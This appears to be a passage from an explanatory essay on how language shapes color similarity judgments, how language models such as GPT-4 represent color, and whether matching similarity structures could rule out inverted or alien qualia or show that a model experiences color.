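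### Similarity judgments in different languages

Language does seem to affect similarity judgments near the borders between color names. In 1984 Kay and Willett Kempton asked speakers of English and of Tarahumara, a language of Mexico, to compare sets of three chips from the green–blue range. A review, *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*, cites this comparison as evidence that having two words for two colors exaggerates how different they seem. Other studies point the same way:

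- Greek has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and *Neurolinguistic Relativity* reports that Greek speakers judge these blues to be more distinct than English speakers do.
- *Color categories* describes differences between speakers of English and of Berinmo, which has only five basic color terms, and concludes that language affects perceived similarity.
- Wakui (2025), in *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison*, notes that a few visits to a small town were enough to affect the similarity judgments of the Himba, cattle herders in southern Africa.

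The psychologist Steven Pinker finds such results unsurprising, because people who have to decide which two of three similar chips go together may pick the two with the same name for lack of a better reason. Winawer and colleagues report that the differences between languages shrink or disappear when people can't rely on names. This suggests that names influence people's judgments rather than how the colors look to them. The ratings in an alignment study are judgments of the same kind, so names may influence them too.

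These experiments mostly used colors from regions where the languages disagree, so they probably exaggerate the effect of language on color space as a whole. In a broader comparison, *Shared cognitive representations of perceptual and semantic structures of basic colors* (Moore, Romney and Hsia, 2000), 41 Mandarin-speaking women in Taiwan and 35 English-speaking women in the United States judged the similarity of eight basic colors and of their names. Moore et al. concluded that the two groups share the same structures, although individuals differed. Moriguchi's study of children also found similar structures in Japan and China.

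But eight basic colors are far apart, so a test with them would miss an effect confined to neighboring shades. Such an effect could also barely change a larger matrix. Suppose five of the 93 colors in the alignment studies are light blues and five are dark blues, and Greek speakers rate each light blue as 1 point further from each dark blue than English speakers do. Only 25 of the 4,278 pairs, or 0.6 percent, would differ. Each of these blues would still have the same ratings with 87 of the other 92 colors, so the two groups' matrices would correlate almost perfectly, and an alignment would probably still match most of the colors.

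Nobody appears to have used label-free alignment to compare similarity ratings from adults who speak different languages. The available evidence suggests that these adults share the overall layout of color space but differ somewhat near the borders between color names.

### How English could inflate a match

These differences could matter more for a language model because it may have learned the same color names as the people rating the colors. Suppose someone uninfluenced by names would rate the difference between two turquoises as 3, and the difference between a green and a nearby blue also as 3. An English speaker might rate the turquoises as 2, because they share a name, and the green and blue as 4. A model that learned mostly from English text might do the same. Its ratings would match the English speaker's perfectly, but partly because both learned the same color names.

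Color labels can change the similarity structure inside an artificial network. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compares two versions of a network, one trained with Russian-style labels for blues and the other with English-style labels. The average dissimilarity between blues was 11.93 in the Russian version and 7.92 in the English one. For greens, which both versions labeled the same way, the averages were 7.08 and 7.05. The network is a simplified model of the brain, but the comparison shows how labels could make colors more distinct even when the rest of the input is the same.

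Kawakita and colleagues compared native English speakers with GPT-4, which they prompted in English. OpenAI has not published the mix of languages in GPT-4's training data, but English is the most common language on the web. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 names colors differently when prompted in Russian, so its similarity ratings might also depend on the language of the prompt.

Researchers could test this by collecting ratings from speakers of English and Greek and prompting the model in both languages. If the model matched each group better when prompted in that group's language, vocabulary would be contributing to the match. They could also have people rehearse digits while rating. If the ratings then matched the model less well but were no less reliable, the raters had probably been relying on color names.

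Even then, the original match with English speakers' ratings would be real, but it would overstate the evidence that the model shares a color space with people in general.

### Color descriptions in ten languages

Loyola and colleagues compared languages inside the models. They studied five text-only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, along with PaliGemma2, which also accepts images. Their main data were 8,521 plain color descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages. They also used 21,364 fanciful names, such as "garden's darkest night", in six languages, and 122 Munsell chips.

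At each layer, they averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a description and measured the distances between descriptions. They compared these distances with the distances between the same colors in CIELAB, after converting each distance *d* into a similarity:

k = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where σ is the median distance. Two colors at the median distance have a similarity of 0.61, and colors at twice and three times that distance have similarities of 0.14 and 0.01. The largest distances therefore count for little. After subtracting the row and column averages, as multidimensional scaling does, they calculated a score that is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Like RSA, this method uses labels to decide which colors correspond.

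The match with CIELAB was weak. For samples of 122 English descriptions, the five text-only models had peak scores of 0.20 to 0.26, falling to between 0.08 and 0.17 at the last layer. Most of the models peaked at the first or second layer measured for English descriptions, although Loyola and colleagues place the peak in early to intermediate layers. The first set of embeddings is taken before the model does any processing. Singh and Chopra's peak came later, perhaps because a model has to combine the parts of a hex code to identify the color, while a word like "green" already stands for one.

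Descriptions that contained a basic color term had peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the rest. Loyola and colleagues infer that basic terms preserve perceptual structure. Shared words could explain part of the difference. "Light green" and "dark green" both contain "green", so their average embeddings would be similar even if every word had a random embedding. The paper reports scores near zero for shuffled and random baselines, but does not describe a test that gives each word a random embedding but keeps the descriptions unchanged.

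Loyola and colleagues then used the same score to compare each model's color structure in one language with its structure in another.

| Agreement between languages | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
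| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

They conclude that the models learn a structure that is partly universal across languages but reflects how people talk about colors more than how colors look. If so, a model could give similar results in several languages without having a humanlike color space, so testing it in more languages alone would not establish a match with human perception.

But the gap between the two kinds of score is hard to interpret, because small samples can raise the scores. With 122 English descriptions, the last-layer scores against CIELAB were roughly two to three times as high as with up to 1,000. Of the 8,521 plain descriptions, 4,677 were in English, and eight of the other nine languages had fewer than 425 each. So the agreement between languages may look stronger than it is.

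The link between color structure and performance is also uncertain. Loyola and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read color information from each layer. For Mistral, the best one distinguished warm from cool colors with 96.7 percent accuracy, though it could probably do this largely by recognizing color words. They report a correlation of 0.70 between one model's match with CIELAB and its accuracy on this task. They calculated 120 correlations, including this one, and 15 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5 percent threshold. The correlations also reuse the same models and layers, so they are not independent tests.

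### CIELAB or human judgments

CIELAB is an imperfect substitute for human judgments, so a weak match with it does not show that a model's color structure differs from people's. When Kawakita and colleagues aligned CIELAB with human ratings of 93 colors, only about 4 percent of the colors matched, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.71. A model that reproduced those ratings exactly would also have a correlation of only 0.71 with CIELAB, lower than the perfect correlation of a program that applied the CIELAB formula.

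Part of the problem, as with the CIEDE2000 formula, is that CIELAB is being used to measure large differences. Martinovic and colleagues point out that such spaces are based on experiments in which people distinguished similar colors. A difference of about 2.3 CIELAB units is barely noticeable. Loyola and colleagues' method gives little weight to the largest distances, but it still includes many far greater than 2.3 units.

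CIELAB is a convenient reference because researchers can calculate a color's coordinates without recruiting anyone. The coordinates also don't depend on the language a rater speaks, which makes CIELAB useful as a control. Researchers could remove the part of the human and model dissimilarities that CIELAB predicts, then check whether the remaining agreement follows the borders between English color names. If it did, shared vocabulary would be a likely explanation.

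Human similarity judgments are the better standard for a claim about human color similarity, because they are the thing the claim is about.

### What a sound reference would include

The right reference depends on the claim. Ratings from English speakers are enough to show that a model predicts how English speakers rate colors. A claim about people in general needs ratings from speakers of several languages, including some with two basic words for blue and some with one word for both green and blue. At least some of the raters should speak only one language, because both vocabularies may influence a bilingual person's ratings.

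All participants should rate the same color patches on calibrated screens. *Colour in Translation* notes that many color names have no exact equivalent in other languages, and using patches avoids translating those names. Researchers would still have to translate the labels on the rating scale and check that people use the scale the same way. Some participants should rate the colors while rehearsing digits, to show how much the structure depends on silent naming. Repeated ratings from each person would show how reliable the answers are and whether a group's average hides different individual structures.

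Color-atypical people need their own reference, since the structure of their color experience did not align with that of color-neurotypical people. A color space averaged across the two groups might not describe anyone.

The researchers should then align the human groups with one another, using the same number of ratings for each, before aligning the model with any of them. The matching rates between human groups would serve as a baseline for the model's. For example, if Greek and English speakers matched on 60 percent of the colors, and a model matched English speakers on 90 percent but Greek speakers on only 40 percent, the model's color structure would be closer to English speakers' ratings than to a color space that people share.

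## Could a structural match rule out inverted or alien qualia?

If two people's ratings of the same colors matched perfectly, that would rule out many inversions. A person with inverted qualia experiences the same qualities as everyone else, but in response to different colors, and so would usually give different ratings. We would learn much less about alien qualia, and even less about a language model, which may not experience anything.

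### Which inversions a match excludes

Suppose Ben's color experiences are inverted relative to Ana's. When he looks at a color *x*, he has the experience that she has when she looks at some other color, *I*(*x*). If *I* swaps red with green, for example, a tomato gives him the experience that grass gives her. Write d_A and d_B for how different two colors look to Ana and to Ben. We can then argue as follows:

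1. If Ana and Ben both have the same two experiences, those experiences are equally different for both of them. So d_B(x, y) = d_A(I(x), I(y)).
2. Ana's and Ben's ratings match, so d_B(x, y) = d_A(x, y).
3. Therefore d_A(x, y) = d_A(I(x), I(y)) for every pair of colors, which makes *I* an automorphism of Ana's color space.

A perfect match therefore excludes every inversion that is not an automorphism. Suppose *I* swaps red with green and yellow with blue, and Ana rates red and yellow 4 apart but green and blue 5 apart. If Ben had this inversion, he should rate red and yellow 5 apart. If he rates them 4 apart, he doesn't have this inversion.

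The first premise is open to question because ratings are judgments, and Ben could have learned from other people which colors to call similar. People who believe in intrinsic qualities still have reason to accept the premise, since how alike two things are usually depends on what each is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's case against Locke's version of the inversion relies on a similar assumption, that apart from the inversion, the inverted person judges the relations between colors normally.

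A match also excludes less when the color space has many automorphisms, as a very regular space does. A post on the forum LessWrong, *inverting qualia with group theory*, models an inversion as a swap of an image's color channels, such as exchanging the amounts of red and green in every pixel. This leaves all RGB distances the same. There are six ways to order three channels, including the original order, and each channel can also be reversed by replacing an amount such as 100 with 255 − 100. This makes 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 automorphisms. If people's ratings followed RGB distance, even a perfect match over every screen color would leave 47 inversions possible.

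Human color space is much less regular. Consider an exchange that swaps 46 pairs of colors among the 93 and leaves one color in place. It sends all but 46 of the 4,278 pairs to a different pair. The exchange is a symmetry only if each pair has the same dissimilarity as the pair it is sent to, so all 2,116 resulting equalities must hold. The encyclopedia describes color differences that would likely break some of them. Dark yellow is brown, which looks quite different from yellow, but dark blue still looks blue. A pale bluish red is pink, but a pale greenish yellow still looks much like a vivid one.

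Ratings contain errors, so researchers can't require the dissimilarities to be exactly equal, and some near-automorphisms can no longer be ruled out. Suppose an inverted matching changes each dissimilarity by 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 7, and each group's average rating for a pair is typically off by 1 point. If the errors are random and independent, the inverted matching will fit better than the correct one about 18 percent of the time, even with 4,278 pairs. With four times as many ratings, the typical error falls to 0.5, and the inverted matching fits better only about once in 3,000 attempts. An inversion that changes each dissimilarity by 0.5 would fit better less than once in a million attempts, even with errors of 1 point.

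Philosophers often call an inversion detectable if it would make any difference to behavior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, the difference might be extremely subtle, so we may not know whether such an inversion occurs.

A match can also fail to rule out small shifts in how colors look. The encyclopedia cites a 1968 experiment by Hurvich and colleagues on unique green, the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Among 50 people, its wavelength ranged from 490 to 520 nanometers, and a light 15 nanometers away from someone's unique green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to them. The same light may look purely green to one person and bluish to another. Suppose each color sample looked to Ben the way a color a third of the way to the next sample looks to Ana. The best matching would probably still pair each sample with itself, giving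 a matching rate of 100 percent.

The published matches between people are also matches between group averages, which can hide a rare inversion. If 6 people in a group of 128 had an inversion that raised their rating for some pair of colors from 2 to 5, the group's average would rise only from 2 to 2.14.

### What a mismatch implies

Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They also conjecture that people whose structures do not map onto each other exactly must have different experiences, which is logically equivalent to saying that a match is necessary. Both claims rely on the first premise of the argument about Ana and Ben, so anyone who thinks that the same two qualities could feel more alike to Ana than to Ben will reject both.

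If the conjecture were applied directly to ratings, it would imply that a person's color experiences change whenever their ratings do. But hardly anyone gives exactly the same ratings twice, and the 93-color experiment kept participants whose two sets of ratings had a correlation as low as 0.5. Nobody would conclude that those participants' color experiences had changed between the two sets.

The conjecture is more plausible as a claim about the structure of experience itself than as a claim about ratings. Researchers can apply it to a mismatch in ratings only after ruling out noise and differences in how people use the scale, as they largely can for red-green color deficiency.

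### Alien colors with human relations

Suppose that Ben has none of Ana's color qualities. His colors are alien to her, but they differ from one another by the same amounts as hers do. The argument against inversion doesn't apply, because its first premise is about experiences that both people have. The irregularity of human color space doesn't rule out this case either, since the alien colors could be irregular in the same way. A match excludes only alien colors with different relations, such as those of a creature whose colors vary in a fourth dimension besides hue, lightness and saturation.

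Strong structuralists deny that Ben's colors would differ from Ana's, since both have the same places in the structure. Other philosophers hold what Sydney Shoemaker called the Frege–Schlick view, that it makes sense to compare one person's experiences at different times but not the experiences of different people. If they are right, there is no fact about whether Ben's colors are alien to Ana.

Shoemaker argued that anyone who accepts comparisons within one person should also accept them between people. His argument is about inversion, but we can adapt it to the woman from the discussion of Harrison's argument, who wakes up to colors she has never seen before and remembers the old ones:

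1. She gets used to the change and talks about colors as everyone else does.
2. She forgets how the old colors looked. Her behavior no longer gives any sign of the change.
3. If this is possible, another person could have had the new colors from birth.

Critics, including Daniel Dennett, doubt the second step. They see no reason to assume that the new qualities are still there once the woman notices nothing unusual. Even before she forgets, she might be misremembering the old ones. A strong structuralist can explain why forgetting would bring back her original colors. Forgetting removes the relations between her old and new colors, so only the original structure remains.

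But it is odd to think that losing a memory could change how a tomato looks. Ratings can't show whether it does, because she would rate the colors in front of her the same way before and after forgetting.

### Adding relations across the senses

Kawakita and colleagues propose adding ratings of similarity across the senses, such as between colors and sounds. A musical note might resemble a particular color, but it would generally resemble other sounds more, so an alignment would not match it to the color. They think collecting more relations would let researchers characterize each experience more uniquely.

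The proposal could help exclude inversions. Suppose swapping red and green left all of Ana's color ratings unchanged. If she then rates a trumpet note as 4 from red and 6 from green, the swap no longer preserves all her ratings, so a match that included the note would exclude the swap. Adding a sound cannot create a new symmetry among the colors, because any swap must still preserve the original color ratings.

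This assumes that the note is closer to red because of what red is like. Ana may simply have learned to associate trumpets with red uniforms. A person with inverted qualia from birth would associate trumpets with whatever experience the uniforms gave him, so his ratings would match hers. The encyclopedia raises the possibility that red's warmth and blue's coolness are not just learned associations with temperature. But people can learn some cross-sensory associations without seeing colors. Early-blind people, like sighted people, tend to think of red as heavier than yellow.

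The ratings would also take much longer to collect. Adding 93 sounds to the 93 colors would increase the number of pairs from 4,278 to 17,205.

More relations would not exclude a being whose experiences were alien in every sense. Let *f* pair each of Ana's experiences with an alien one, and suppose the alien experiences have the same dissimilarities:

d′(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y).

Alien qualia could have the same similarity structure as human qualia whether there are 93 experiences or 93 million, so adding more experiences never rules them out. If the structure also includes similarities between colors and sounds, it is harder for someone to match it with alien colors but human sounds, because her alien red would have to resemble a trumpet note exactly as much as human red does. With enough cross-sensory ratings, each experience might have a unique place in the structure, but only strong structuralists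 think that this place determines the experience's quality.

Hendren and colleagues would look for structure inside each quality instead. According to integrated information theory, which they support, the experience of red has an internal structure that introspection can't reveal, because red "just feels monolithically red". They suggest that groups of densely connected, color-selective neurons might produce this structure. Researchers could calculate how the neurons in each group affect one another, then check whether the similarities between the resulting structures match people's similarity ratings.

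If the theory is right, two people could give matching ratings even though their colors had different internal structures, and brain measurements could in principle reveal the difference. But scientists know too little about the relevant neurons to do this, and the calculation is very demanding. The theory's claim that an experience corresponds to a structure of causes and effects is a conjecture, and someone who believes experience has qualities beyond structure could reject it.

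### Three readings of GPT-4's match

Before asking whether GPT-4's colors are inverted or alien, we would need some reason to think that it experiences colors at all.

Kawakita and colleagues use GPT-4's match to illustrate why a match is not sufficient, and say they do not claim language models are conscious. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), Taniguchi and colleagues propose comparing models' internal structures with human qualia structures, but they too deny that a correspondence is enough for consciousness.

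Even if GPT-4 experiences nothing, its match with human ratings doesn't refute strong structuralism. Someone might argue that GPT-4 would then have the structure of human color experience without the experience, so structure can't be all there is to experience. But strong structuralists identify an experience by its relations to other experiences, and a system without experiences has no such relations. They also mean the whole structure of experience, of which the similarities among 93 colors are a small part. The match would refute only the cruder view that anything with a humanlike dissimilarity matrix has humanlike experiences. A spreadsheet of the average human ratings already refutes that view, because it would match people perfectly and experiences nothing.

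A structuralist might instead conclude that if GPT-4 has color experiences, they are like ours. Rosenthal's theory supports a similar claim about machines that perceive colors, though he would allow that all their color qualities might be unconscious. A weak structuralist could conclude only that any color experiences GPT-4 has are arranged like ours, so the colors themselves could still be alien.

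Both conclusions assume that GPT-4's ratings would reflect its experiences. In *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, Marlo Paßler and Adrien Doerig say that researchers have to make this assumption about people under normal conditions, but that it can fail if a participant is biased or coerced. GPT-4's prompt invited it to predict other people's answers, which is not a normal way to ask someone about their own experience. If the model had any experiences while processing hex codes, they might be structured like strings of characters, while its ratings followed what it had learned about human vision. To support the conditional conclusion, researchers would need evidence that any such experiences were connected with the ratings.

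On the most cautious reading, the match shows only that GPT-4 can predict the color ratings people report. Kawakita and colleagues say it remains unclear whether GPT-4 represents colors internally as people do.

This reading fits the evidence best because it explains the match without assuming anything about experience. A similar explanation may apply when models talk about being conscious. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) argues that they can describe themselves as conscious simply because the concept is part of their training data. GPT-4's ability to predict reports means that the ratings give us no reason to think it has experiences, though it doesn't show that GPT-4 lacks them.

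Paßler and Doerig borrow the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail happens to look like Winston Churchill. People's descriptions of color influenced GPT-4's training, so its match is more like a portrait, which looks like Churchill because the painter was copying him. The portrait's resemblance tells us about Churchill and the painter, but it gives us no reason to think that the portrait is alive, and GPT-4's match likewise gives us no reason to think that it experiences color.

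### How much a match should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how strongly a match supports the claim that a model has color experiences:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match, given experience) / P(match, given no experience).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model like GPT-4 has color experiences. She also thinks that a model trained on so much human writing has a 90 percent chance of matching human ratings, whether or not it has color experiences. Out of 1,000 such models, she would expect 100 to have color experiences and 90 of those to match. She would also expect 810 of the 900 models without color experiences to match. So 90 of the 900 matching models would have color experiences, which is still 10 percent.

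The match therefore gives her no reason to change her estimate, and the same would be true for someone who started at 1 percent or 60 percent. A mismatch wouldn't give anyone a reason either, because it is also equally likely in both cases.

The result changes if the two chances differ. If a model without color experiences had only a 30 percent chance of matching, the match would raise her estimate from 10 to 25 percent. The 30 percent figure might be reasonable for a model that had learned little from human descriptions of color. A match could even count against experience, because a model that experienced colors might report its own nonhuman similarities instead of predicting ours. If that reduced its chance of matching to 60 percent, while a model without experiences still had a 90 percent chance, her estimate would fall to about 7 percent.

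The same rule explains why a match between people is better evidence against inversion than against alien qualia. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Ben has an inversion that would change his ratings. If he would match Ana 5 percent of the time with the inversion and 90 percent of the time without it, a match reduces the chance of inversion to about 0.6 percent. Now suppose instead there is a 10 percent chance that Ben's colors are alien but related to one another in the same way as Ana's. A match is equally likely whether or not his colors are alien, so the chance stays at 10 percent.

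The table shows what each view implies if noise does not explain the result and the ratings reflect whatever experiences the subject has. We have no reason to assume that GPT-4's ratings reflect whatever experiences it has, so the entries for models do not apply to its match with humans without further evidence.

| View | Two people match | Two people do not match | A model matches people | A model does not match people |
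|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong structuralism | They have the same color experiences, if their whole structures match | They have different color experiences | Any color experiences it has are the same as ours, if the whole structure matches | Any color experiences it has are different from ours |
| Rosenthal's quality space theory | They have the same color qualities, if they can also tell the same colors apart | Some of their color qualities differ | If it perceives colors, its qualities are like ours, but may all be unconscious | If it perceives colors, some of its qualities differ from ours |
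| Qualia structure paradigm, as in Kawakita and colleagues | They meet one necessary condition for having the same experiences | They have different experiences, by conjecture | We can't tell whether it is conscious | Any color experiences it has are different from ours, if the conjecture extends to models |
| Quality beyond structure | Their experiences have the same relations but may differ in quality | Their experiences differ at least in their relations | We can't tell whether it has experiences or what they are like | Any color experiences it has differ from ours at least in their relations |
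| Integrated information theory, as in Hendren and colleagues | They meet one necessary condition, but their colors may differ in internal structure | They have different experiences | We can't tell without studying the causal structure of the system running it | Any color experiences it has are different from ours |
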